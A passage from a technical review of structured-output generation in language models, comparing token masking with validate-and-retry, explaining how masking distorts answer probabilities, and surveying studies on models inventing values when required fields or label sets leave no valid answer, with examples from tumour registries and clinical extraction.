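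The harm from over-constraining is less obvious because the output is still valid. The fixed field order is a mild case, since most programs that read JSON ignore the order, but it can lower a model's score. Cao and colleagues tested DiffusionGemma, a model that fills in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, on a benchmark of function calls. It scored 37.27 per cent when it had to follow the schema's order and 81.56 per cent when it could use any order. A mask can also lower validity. *STAGE* (2026) describes a small model trained to produce JSON from source texts. Adding XGrammar to the trained model cut its schema validity by four points, which the paper attributes to the mask removing tokens that the model would have used correctly.

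### Retrying on validation errors

The obvious alternative to masking is to validate the output and retry if it fails. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) compared the two on the same 9,558 schemas. With the provider's structured-output feature on, GPT-5 nano produced valid output for 50.2 per cent of schemas and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 77.9 per cent. With the feature off, their first attempts were valid for 86 and 91 per cent. Up to five retries, each with the validator's error messages added to the prompt, raised this to 94 and 98 per cent. The abstract summarises the retry results as 95 per cent coverage with an extra 1 to 3 seconds per schema.

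Masking did worse than a single unaided attempt, probably because the providers' systems rejected many schemas outright, as they had for Geng and colleagues, and each rejection counts as a failure. An ordinary validator avoids this problem because it works on the complete document, so it can check for repeated items or compare two fields without predicting anything. On the function-call schemas, which the providers' systems could handle, masking and retries performed almost equally well. GPT-5 nano reached 97.0 per cent with masking and 98.8 per cent with retries.

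Retries have limits as well. If each GPT-5 nano attempt had an independent 14 per cent chance of failing, about one schema in 130,000 would fail six times in a row. But 6 in 100 schemas still had no valid output after the retries, so the failures must cluster on particular schemas. Giving the model error messages helped most on these schemas. On schemas with more than 500 fields, GPT-5 nano reached 86.6 per cent when it started again without error messages and 92.1 per cent with them. On most other collections the difference was under two points.

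Lee and colleagues point out that JSON is very common in training data, so models may do worse at retrying in a rarer format. Smaller models may also need masking more. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 JSON tasks. A single unmasked attempt matched the schema 57.1 per cent of the time. Drawing ten attempts and discarding those that were not readable JSON raised this to 80.9 per cent, but took about 17 seconds per task. The masking tools Guidance, Outlines and XGrammar reached 85 to 90 per cent in under 4 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair to retrying, because the filter did not check whether the output fitted the schema.

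For a closed label set, retrying has much the same side effect as masking. If the model answers "see comment" and the error message lists the three permitted labels, the model will probably choose one of them next, whether or not the pathology report supports it.

### Outputs that never finish

The rule in step 3 ensures that the text so far could still become valid, but not that the model will complete valid output before it runs out of tokens. OpenAI's guide describes an extreme case in JSON mode. JSON permits any amount of white space between elements, so a model that has not been told to write JSON may produce spaces until it reaches the token limit.

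Collura and colleagues propose a mask that accounts for the remaining length. Before generation starts, their software estimates how many tokens are needed to finish from each state. During generation, it blocks any token that would leave too few tokens to finish. In their example, the output must be balanced brackets followed by an "x", and the limit is three tokens. After one opening bracket, two tokens remain, just enough for ")x". The ordinary rule would allow a second opening bracket, but finishing would then take three more tokens, so the software blocks it. On the 100 JSON tasks, the output matched the schema every time with all three models they tested.

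They argue that ordinary masking fails because it never steers the model towards an ending. That can explain unfinished outputs, but their results suggest a second cause. When they raised the limit from 120 tokens to 4,096, 99 per cent of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B with Outlines were complete, readable JSON, but only 91 per cent matched the schema. With SynCode, another tool, the figures were 100 and 83 per cent. A mask built from the full schema would not have let the complete outputs that didn't match end where they did, so the tools must have been enforcing something looser. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that, on the same tasks, masking with a grammar made from each task's schema did much better than masking with a general JSON grammar.

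### What the providers guarantee

Most developers use masking through a provider's API and never see the grammar. The providers describe the result in strong terms. OpenAI lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" among the benefits, Anthropic promises output that is "Always valid", and Google Cloud's *Structured output*, a guide for business customers, says that output "always adheres to a specific schema". The same pages contain exceptions:

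| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | may break the schema | may break the schema | no exception stated |
| Output cut off at the token limit | may break the schema | may break the schema | no exception stated |
| `minimum` and `maximum` | unsupported | supported, except on fine-tuned models | supported |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | unsupported | supported | reference keyword not on the supported list |
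| Effect of an unsupported keyword | error | error | the system ignores the keyword |
| Capitals in enum values | not guaranteed | no exception stated | no exception stated |

When a model declines a request for safety reasons, Anthropic's API still returns the success code 200, and only the field for the stop reason, which reads "refusal", shows what happened. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. It also warns that its content filter can halt an output partway through. No mask can complete a record after the token limit has stopped it, so developers should expect cut-off outputs on Google Cloud too, although its list of considerations doesn't mention them.

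The entry on `minimum` and `maximum` shows that some gaps in enforcement are a provider's choice. Even a finite-state machine can restrict an age in whole years to the range from 0 to 120, because that range is a list of 121 short strings, although Lee and colleagues list numerical limits among the things that context-free grammars can't express. OpenAI supports such limits. Anthropic returns an error if a developer sends them directly. Most of its software libraries instead remove the limits from the schema and mention them in the field's description, so masking enforces the age's type but not its range. In some cases, the libraries then check the answer against the original schema.

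Google Cloud's treatment of unsupported keywords is riskier because it ignores them without returning an error, which is under-constraining by design. Its supported list doesn't include `pattern`, which makes a string follow a given format. If a registry used `pattern` to check hospital numbers, the developer would get no error, and the output could contain numbers in the wrong format.

Anthropic's exception for capitalization matters most for closed label sets. The output's capitalization can differ from the schema's, typically in the first letter of a word after a space, so a label listed as "In situ" could be returned as "In Situ". The response has no error or special stop reason, and a registry that counted only the rows marked "In situ" would miss that row. Ignoring case when matching labels solves this, but only if no two labels differ by case alone. A transfusion database that lists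 the Rh blood-group antigens "C" and "c" would need other names for them.

Providers also limit schema size. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enum values across a whole schema, which is enough for tumour behaviour but not for a diagnosis coding system with tens of thousands of codes. Google Cloud returns an error for schemas that are too complex, and suggests using fewer enum values. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar, and at most 16 fields with a choice of types. A field that may hold either text or null counts towards the 16, so a registry can't allow null in 30 text fields in one request. Adding a label such as "not stated" to each enum avoids the limit.

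Developers can catch most of these failures with a few lines of code that check the stop reason and run every output through an ordinary validator using the original schema. The validator would flag "In Situ", an age of 430 and a half-finished record, but it would pass "malignant" for the fibroadenoma.

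## What masking does to the probability of each answer

A mask takes probability away from forbidden tokens and distributes it among the allowed ones. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, masking can't make the true answer less likely. But the proof also applies to every wrong answer that the schema allows, and a wrong answer can gain much more probability than the true one.

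### Why the true answer can't become less likely

Suppose that the true answer $Y$ has $T$ tokens. For each position $t$, let $p_t$ be the model's probability for the right token, given the prompt, any reasoning and the earlier tokens of $Y$. Let $Z_t$ be the combined probability of all the tokens that the mask allows at that position. Without masking, the probability of the whole answer is $P(Y) = p_1 \times \dots \times p_T$. With masking, the software divides each $p_t$ by $Z_t$, so

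$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y) = \frac{p_1}{Z_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_T}{Z_T} = \frac{P(Y)}{Z(Y)}, \qquad Z(Y) = Z_1 \times \dots \times Z_T.$$

Each $Z_t$ is a sum of probabilities, so neither it nor the product $Z(Y)$ can exceed 1. Dividing $P(Y)$ by $Z(Y)$ therefore can't make $P(Y)$ smaller. In the three-label example above, "benign" with its closing quotation mark and brace had a probability of 0.30 × 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.99, or 0.23. The allowed tokens at the four steps had total probabilities of 0.40, 0.97, 0.80 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.31. Masking therefore raised the probability of "benign" from 0.23 to 0.75.

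Masking raises the probability of the true answer whenever it removes a token that had some probability at some step in generating $Y$. If the model would have followed the schema anyway, $Z(Y)$ is close to 1 and masking barely changes that probability. A schema that rules out more wrong answers, for example by limiting the answer to whole numbers from 0 to 999, makes $Z(Y)$ smaller and the increase larger.

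The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The masked and unmasked runs use the same prompt, ask for the same output format and start from the same reasoning, meaning any text that the model writes before its answer.
- The schema allows the true answer. If a label set omits it, masking reduces its probability to zero.
- The mask enforces exactly that schema, and at every step at least one allowed token has a probability above zero.
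- Invalid outputs count as wrong, even if a reader could tell what they mean.
- The program samples tokens according to their probabilities, and accuracy means the expected accuracy over many runs.

In the three-label example, whether masking helps depends on the rule about invalid outputs. The model's first token was `Ben` with probability 0.50 and `ben` with probability 0.30. A registry that ignores capitals would accept both, so without masking the model starts on the right label 80 per cent of the time. The mask removes `Ben`, which lowers the figure to 75 per cent. Masking therefore does slight harm under lenient scoring, although it helps under strict scoring.

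The proof holds the reasoning fixed because a mask that also covers the reasoning can remove good reasoning. Accuracy falls to zero if the mask blocks every line of reasoning that leads to the true answer, and is perfect if it leaves only those lines. Most real constraints remove some good reasoning and some bad, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that accuracy can then rise or fall. The proof also doesn't compare a request for JSON with a request for plain text, since those are different prompts.

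The derivation holds for any valid answer $Y$, true or false, so masking can't make "malignant" less likely for a benign tumour either. Compared with the same prompt without a mask, masking increases the expected number of undetected errors or leaves it unchanged.

### How masking can reverse the ranking of answers

$Z(Y)$ differs between answers, because the mask removes more probability on the way to some answers than to others. Suppose that a registry allows only "benign" and "malignant", that the tumour is benign, and that a model's vocabulary splits the labels into `ben`+`ign` and `mal`+`ignant`. The model gives these made-up probabilities:

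```
start ─┬─ mal 0.5 ──┬─ ignant 0.2
       │            └─ formed 0.8
       ├─ ben 0.4 ──── ign 1.0
       └─ other 0.1
```

There are two ways to get from these numbers to a valid answer. A program could look at whole outputs, discard the invalid ones and rescale the rest so that they add up to 100 per cent. Statisticians call this conditioning on validity. Or it could mask token by token. The results differ:

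| Output | Without masking | Conditioned on validity | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| malignant | 10% | 20% | 56% |
| malformed | 40% | – | – |
| anything else | 10% | – | – |

The formula gives the last column. For "benign", $Z$ is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, and 0.40/0.9 is 0.44. For "malignant", $Z$ is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and 0.10/0.18 is 0.56. Masking raises the probability of the true answer by 4 percentage points, as the proof implies, and that of the wrong answer by 46. Over 100 runs, the registry could expect 40 correct entries, 10 undetected errors and 50 flagged failures without masking, compared with 44 correct entries and 56 undetected errors with it.

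Most of the probability of `mal` comes from "malformed", so a high probability for `mal` is poor evidence that the model favours "malignant". But the mask only checks whether `mal` can begin a permitted label. When it blocks `formed` one step later, the program can no longer choose `ben`.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives an even worse result. Without a mask, the program writes `mal` and then `formed`, and any validator rejects "malformed". With a mask, it writes `mal` and then `ignant`, the only token allowed, and the validator accepts a record of a cancer that the patient doesn't have.

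This problem is avoidable for a short label set. A program that samples without a mask and retries until the output is valid would record "benign" 80 per cent of the time, after two attempts on average. Scoring every label, as described above, compares 0.40 with 0.10 and always picks "benign". The distortion also disappears if every label is a single token and the model always closes the field after it, because $Z$ is then the same for every label.

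Park and colleagues showed the effect in Mixtral 8x7B. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, about 90 per cent of its strings did. When they applied a mask that allowed only "00000" and every five-digit string starting with 1, the share fell to 30 per cent. The model was about as likely to start with 0 as with 1, and after a 0 the mask forced it to write "00000".

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the same case for a model that gives all 32 five-digit binary strings equal probability. The mask allows 17 of them, so each should come up 1 time in 17, but under masking "00000" comes up half the time. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting several tokens and then checking them.

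The drop from 90 to 30 per cent does not contradict the proof, because the two results use different scoring. The 90 per cent figure includes strings of any length, many of which break the mask's rules. The proof implies that the unmasked figure would be at most 30 per cent if invalid strings counted as wrong.

### Sampling methods that correct the distortion

In 2024, Park and colleagues introduced the term *grammar-aligned decoding* for generating each valid output with the model's probability for it, conditional on the output being valid. In the tumour example, these probabilities are 80 per cent for "benign" and 20 per cent for "malignant". *AdapTrack* (2025) expresses the same goal as preserving the ratio between the model's probabilities for any two valid answers. Masking changed the ratio of "benign" to "malignant" from 4:1 to 4:5.

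An exact method would choose each token $t$ after the text $s$ with probability

$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)\,c(st)}{\sum_{u} p(u)\,c(su)},$$

where $c(st)$ is the chance that the model would end up with a valid output if it continued from there without a mask. Park and colleagues call $c$ the expected future grammaticality. In the tumour example, $c$ is 0.2 after `mal` and 1 after `ben`. The weights are then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which gives the right 20 and 80 per cent. Ordinary masking treats $c$ as 1 whenever it is above zero.

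Computing $c$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as "generally impractical". Retrying without a mask also gives the right probabilities, but it can take too long. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs fitted their grammar. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that need less computation.

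Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and adjusts its probabilities after each sample. Suppose the first sample is "malignant". The mask removed 0.8 of the probability after `mal`, so ASAp lowers its estimate of $c$ there from 1 to 0.2, and from then on it chooses `mal` 20 per cent of the time. The estimates provably converge to the true values. But the first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, and the estimates apply to only one prompt, so a registry that wants one answer for each pathology report would gain nothing.

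ASAp can also be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, mostly short programs, and on some of them the probabilities had barely improved by the end. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, masking produced a correct program 363 times and ASAp 69 times. Overall, they report no strong effect on the number of problems solved.

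*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats masking and ASAp as versions of one algorithm. After an error, masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the beginning. The paper proposes going back a random distance, which trades some accuracy in the probabilities for speed.

Other methods work on each output separately. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked output, cut it at a random point and generate the rest again with the mask on. They then keep either the old version or the new one, using a rule that compares their probabilities under the model and corrects for how likely masking is to produce each. Every version is valid, and as these steps are repeated, the probability of each output approaches the model's own probability for it, given that the output is valid.

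Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, generate several outputs in parallel and weight each one by $Z_t$ at every step. The program copies outputs with high weights and drops those with low ones. With nine outputs in the tumour example, about five would start with `mal` and four with `ben` after masking. At the next step, each `mal` output gets a weight of 0.2 and each `ben` output gets a weight of 1, so the totals are 1 and 4, which restores the ratio of 20 to 80.

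Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, also generate outputs side by side, but add a simpler statistical model that approximates the language model and predicts which tokens lead to valid endings. Özgü and colleagues estimate $c$ directly by collecting 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar, recording which are valid, and training a small model to predict validity from the masking software's current state and the next token. *GrammarRL* instead trains the language model itself with the mask on, using rewards for complete outputs.

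The table compares four of these methods with ordinary masking. KL divergence measures how far a method's probabilities are from the target, and zero means they are the same.

| Method | Measured benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, ten rounds | KL divergence 2.1 to 5.1 times lower; tests reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches instead of 28.3% | ten more full or partial generations per output |
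| Lipkin and colleagues, five outputs | accuracy of database queries 60.8% instead of 56.9%; of planning goals 52.8% instead of 18% | 3 to 5 times the running time |
| Dang and colleagues, eight outputs | accuracy of database queries 69.1% instead of 59.8% | eight outputs, each about 3 times slower per token than without a mask |
| Özgü and colleagues | KL divergence 4 to 5 times lower | 2.5 to 3.6 seconds per output instead of 3.0, plus training for each grammar |

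Some of these gains come from avoiding dead ends, where a partial output can no longer become valid. Lipkin and colleagues saw no gain in designing molecules or matching text patterns. They suggest this is because the mask for these tasks allowed only text that could still become valid. An enum's mask also does this, so a registry might gain less than the table suggests. In the study by Dang and colleagues, most of the improvement came from generating eight outputs and reweighting them, which reached 67.2 per cent without the extra statistical model.

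The method from Özgü and colleagues is much faster than ASAp, which took about 84 minutes to produce a single database query with a full SQL grammar. But they measured only how closely the probabilities matched the target, not whether the answers were right. Their results on four database queries were also mixed, with ordinary masking closest to the target on one.

Moving the probabilities closer to the model's own distribution does not necessarily produce more correct answers, because that distribution can be wrong. If the tumour in the example were malignant, correcting the distortion would cut the chance of a right answer from 56 to 20 per cent. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found a mild case of this mismatch when they compared three variants of their method, as the variant closest to the target had the lowest code coverage. None of these studies tested a plain classification task, and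 for a short label set, scoring every label gives the exact probabilities anyway.

### Counting flagged and undetected errors

The effect on a registry depends on what happens to the outputs that would have been invalid without the mask. With greedy decoding, masking changes only those outputs. If an unmasked output is valid, the mask allows every token in it, and each token was already the most probable at its step, so masking leaves the output unchanged.

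Suppose that a registry processes 1,000 reports with greedy decoding. With prompt-only control it gets 900 correct entries, 40 valid but wrong ones and 60 flagged failures. Masking then turns the 60 failures into valid entries, half of them right:

| | Prompt-only | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | 900 | 930 |
| Undetected errors | 40 | 70 |
| Flagged failures | 60 | 0 |
| Value accuracy | 90% | 93% |
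| Errors among accepted entries | 4.3% | 7.0% |

Value accuracy has risen by 3 points, so a benchmark score would improve. But the registry now holds 70 wrong entries instead of 40, and a researcher who picks an entry at random is more likely to get a wrong one.

To find the break-even point, let $r$ be the share of the 60 rescued cases that masking gets right. The error rate among accepted entries does not rise if

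$$\frac{40 + 60(1-r)}{1000} \le \frac{40}{940}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad r \ge \frac{900}{940} \approx 95.7\%.$$

Rescued records lower the accuracy of the accepted data unless they are at least as accurate as the records accepted without masking. The registry accepted 940 entries without masking, and 900 of them were correct, so masking must get at least 58 of the 60 rescued records right. Even if it got all 60 right, the original 40 errors would remain.

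In the Qwen3-8B tool-call results described earlier, masking made another 15.5 per cent of the calls well-formed but raised accuracy by only 5.5 points, so undetected errors rose from 32.5 to 42.5 per cent of all calls. If masking left the already well-formed calls unchanged, only about 35 per cent of the newly well-formed ones were correct. That is far below the break-even point of about 62 per cent (52.0/84.5), which is the accuracy of the calls that were well-formed without masking.

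The value of $r$ depends on why the outputs were invalid. Suppose 40 of the registry's 60 failures are slips such as "Benign.", which either masking or a line of code would repair correctly, and masking gets 10 of the other 20 right. Using masking for every report gives 950 correct entries and 50 undetected errors. Repairing the slips with code and sending the other 20 reports to a person leaves 40 undetected errors among the 980 automatic entries.

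Whether 20 reviews are worth 10 fewer errors depends on how much worse an error is than a review. Suppose that an undetected error is $k$ times as bad as a review, and that reviewers always find the right answer. Masking a would-be failure saves one review and causes $1-r$ errors on average, so it is worthwhile only if $(1-r)k$ is less than 1, or $r > 1 - 1/k$. If an error is twice as bad as a review, masking must give the right answer on more than half of the reports where the model would fail to give a valid answer without it. If an error is 20 times as bad, because a patient might receive the wrong treatment, masking must be right on more than 95 per cent of those reports.

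## When none of the allowed values is right

The calculations above assume that the label set contains a right answer, but sometimes it doesn't. A pathology report might give the size and position of a breast tumour without stating whether it is benign or malignant. If the registry's field allows only those two labels, the model faces a *forced choice*: it must write one of them to give a valid output, although the report supports neither. The proof that masking can't make the true answer less likely assumes that the schema allows the true answer, so it doesn't apply here.

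Required text fields cause the same problem. Suppose a registry requires the referring doctor's email address, but the letter gives only a name and a hospital. A model can easily make up a plausible address from these. If the schema also enforces the email format, a mask blocks "not given" and the model has to write something that looks like an address, which a validator will accept.

Such fields are common because OpenAI makes developers mark every field in a schema as required. A developer can make a field effectively optional only by letting it hold null. OpenAI's guide shows this for a temperature unit whose type is "string or null" and whose enum lists "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, this example still forbids null, because null isn't in the enum. A developer who copies it should add null to the enum too. On Google Cloud, fields are optional by default, and marking one as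 required will "force the model to provide a value".

OpenAI's guide warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, because the model tries to comply anyway. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty parameters or a set sentence instead. This works only if the schema allows those outputs, and a mask that permits only "benign" and "malignant" would block both. Google Cloud warns that when the prompt lacks the necessary context, the model answers mainly from its training data. Anthropic's guide to tool calls, *define tools*, recommends the Opus model for ambiguous queries because it asks for clarification, and notes that the smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters".

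Some prompts explicitly ask for filler. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells models that if they can't find a required value and the schema gives no default, they should use the first value in the enum, or "#" in a text field. Someone can find and remove every "#" later. But the first value in the registry's enum is "benign", so each report that doesn't state the value would add a benign tumour that can't be told apart from the real ones.

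### Invented values in required fields

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. The input couldn't answer this question, so any specific answer was an invention. The models answered in prose, in JSON with abstention values ("insufficient_evidence" or null), or in JSON with required fields and no abstention values. The table shows how often they invented a reaction, in per cent:

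| Model | Prose | JSON with abstention values | JSON without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100 | 92–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that a schema can cause a model to invent an answer. It reported the lack of evidence in 39 of 40 prose answers but invented a reaction in all 40 forms that offered no abstention value. The format made less difference for most of the open models, because eight of the nine already invented reactions in at least 82 per cent of their prose answers.

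Haiku scored zero in the last column because it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. A registry would flag this as a failure. When the form offered abstention values, Haiku instead filled it in and invented a reaction 58 per cent of the time, and a registry would not detect those errors.

These tests stated the schema only in the prompt, so models could refuse. Usman repeated them with token masking on five open models. Even when the mask allowed abstention values, all five invented reactions in every trial and never abstained on the overall sentiment, the themes of the replies or the sample quotation. Two models did answer "insufficient_evidence" when rating how controversial the post was, 12 times in total. Usman did not test the commercial models with masking, so it is unclear what Haiku would do if it couldn't refuse.

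The type of field also matters. In a second test, each of 20 support tickets recorded a customer's call but included no transcript. GPT-5.5 filled the required sentiment enum every time, for example with "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket from someone who had called before. But it never invented a customer quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. An enum doesn't allow such a note unless the developer adds a value for it. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

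Telling a model not to guess may not be enough. An instruction not to infer sentiment cut invention in prose from 39 to 4 per cent in an earlier version of the task. When fields were required and had no abstention values, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials. Phi-4, an open model, stopped inventing values but returned null in every field, which that schema did not allow.

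The inputs were artificial, and results on one kind of document may not apply to another. Sonnet invented reactions to 90 per cent of the social media posts but invented nothing for the support tickets, where it refused to fill in the form.

### Multiple-choice tests with no right option

Multiple-choice tests allow a larger experiment, because researchers can delete the right option and know that every remaining one is wrong. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions that originally had ten options. They told nine models to answer "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices was correct. The share of usable answers in which a model still chose a wrong option ranged from 9.9 per cent for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano. It was 11.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 20.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

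Not knowing the mathematics doesn't explain most of these errors. Kim and Jung looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs when the right option was present. When it was absent, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4 per cent.

The prompt gave 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a guess was worthwhile if its chance of being right exceeded 1 in 5. Some wrong answers could therefore have been reasonable guesses, but changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2, which moves the threshold to 1 in 9 or 1 in 3, had little effect. The wording of the instruction mattered much more. On questions it had reliably solved before, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9.1 per cent of the time when told to abstain if no choice was correct, and 32.5 per cent of the time when told to abstain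 if unsure.

Models may handle missing answers better in mathematics, because they can work out the answer first and then check it against the options. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14.4 per cent in mathematics. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, including the number of options.

Models are also less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong options look plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested lists that included "none of the above" but no other correct choice. When the other choices were random, models picked "none of the above" in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. On lists from a dataset about the European Court of Human Rights, they did so in only 7 to 37 per cent. A registry's labels are more like the legal choices, since "benign" and "malignant" are both plausible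 for almost any tumour.

### What an abstention value costs

A test in which every question lacks a right option can't detect overuse, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect score. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured both errors. They removed the right answers to two in every five questions about long passages and left the other three answerable. In one version, "none of these" was an option on every question. In another, only the instructions mentioned that the model could answer "none". The table shows six of their eleven models, in per cent:

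| Model | Wrong option chosen, "none" only in instructions | Wrong option chosen, "none" in the list | Needless abstention, "none" in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0 | 10.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.7 | 33.7 | 13.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.2 | 44.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7 | 52.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 | 45.7 | 18.9 |

The first two columns cover unanswerable questions and the third covers answerable ones. Listing "none" as an option reduced wrong answers for every model, so an abstention value belongs in the label set as well as in the instructions. But most open models still gave a wrong answer to about half the unanswerable questions, and even the best model abstained on 18 per cent of the answerable ones. Eltahir and colleagues switched off extended reasoning or set it to its lowest level, so these models may do better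 in normal use.

Whether an abstention value is worthwhile depends on how often the source has no answer. Let $u$ be the share of such reports, $f$ the share of them for which the model still invents a value, and $a$ the rate of needless abstention. Compared with a forced choice, the abstention value prevents $u(1-f)$ undetected errors per report and sends $u(1-f) + (1-u)a$ reports to a person. If an undetected error is $k$ times as bad as a review, the abstention value is worthwhile when

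$$k > 1 + \frac{(1-u)\,a}{u\,(1-f)}.$$

At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates, if 100 of 1,000 reports are silent, the abstention value prevents about 90 errors and causes 162 needless reviews. Including it is worthwhile if an error is at least 2.8 times as bad as a review. If only 10 reports are silent, that threshold rises to about 21. Both thresholds are overestimates, because they assume that the model would have been right wherever it abstained needlessly.

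The wording of the abstention value can change how often models use it. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), Tam, Wu and colleagues replaced the right answer with a phrase meaning that none of the other options was correct. An 8B Llama model chose "None of the above" in 32.3 per cent of cases but "Answer not found" in only 13.4 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 47.6 and 37.6 per cent.

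Training can make a model abstain more often, but it can also lower accuracy on questions where the model could abstain but shouldn't. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong answers, including questions with "None of the above" as an option. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent when "None of the above" was the right answer, but fell from 64.1 to 54.7 per cent when it was a wrong one. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

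Models show a similar weakness on medical questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer to 68 questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician checked each one. Accuracy fell from 93 to 84 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and from 81 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy of the six tested, all of which are now old.

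### Separating the reasons for a missing answer

A single label such as "unknown" merges at least four situations, each of which calls for a different response:

| Situation | Example | Value | What the registry can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned in the source | the report gives only the tumour's size and position | `not_stated` | look for another document |
| Mentioned but ambiguous | "suspicious for malignancy but not diagnostic" | `unclear` | ask a pathologist |
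| True value missing from the list | a borderline phyllodes tumour, a breast tumour between benign and malignant | `not_in_list` | consider adding a label |
| Field not applicable | the sample contains only normal tissue | `not_applicable` | nothing |

The distinction affects statistics as well. Someone calculating the share of tumours that are malignant should exclude samples without a tumour but needs to know how many tumours have no recorded behaviour. This schema keeps the four situations apart:

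```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "tumour_behaviour": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["benign", "malignant", "not_stated",
               "unclear", "not_in_list", "not_applicable"]
    },
    "unlisted_value": { "type": ["string", "null"] }
  },
  "required": ["tumour_behaviour", "unlisted_value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

For the phyllodes tumour, the model would write "not_in_list" in the first field and "borderline" in the second. The schema doesn't prevent contradictions, such as "benign" in the first field and "borderline" in the second, but a line of code can detect them. For the doctor's email address, the developer can use one field for the status and another that holds either an address or null.

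Technical failures need a record outside the schema. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), which extracts data from case reports of sarcoma, a type of cancer, gives the model up to three attempts at each field. If all three fail validation, the software leaves out the field and logs the error. When the source doesn't mention something, the record holds "unknown" for a number or an empty list for a set of labels. But an empty list could also mean that the true value wasn't among the permitted labels.

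Yes/no fields also need to distinguish an explicit "no" from missing information. A note that says the patient didn't cough up blood is different from one that never mentions it. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this difference on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical calculators. One calculator, the HEART score for chest pain, puts patients with 0 to 3 points at low risk and those with 4 to 6 at moderate risk. If the notes support 2 points but omit a blood test worth up to 2 more, the total could be from 2 to 4. Treating the missing test as normal gives 2 points and a low-risk label.

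Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code asked a simulated clinician about unknown findings that could change the risk category. This put 99.4 per cent of patients in the right category. When the code treated missing findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2 per cent, and 8.5 per cent of patients received too low a risk category. Vera Zúñiga had selected the cases so that half of the notes didn't determine the category, so the effect in practice could be smaller or larger. The documented facts determined the category in only 52 per cent of 584 published case reports.

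Models don't consistently distinguish "no" from "not documented". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, used three differently worded prompts to extract 17 yes/no/not_documented fields from hospital discharge summaries. Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6 per cent were between "no" and "not_documented", and only 1.9 per cent were between "yes" and "no". The study measured consistency, so it doesn't show which prompt was right, but it suggests that a registry should test how well its model separates the two values before relying on the difference. If the model separates them badly, code can merge them later, but splitting a merged value requires going back to the source.

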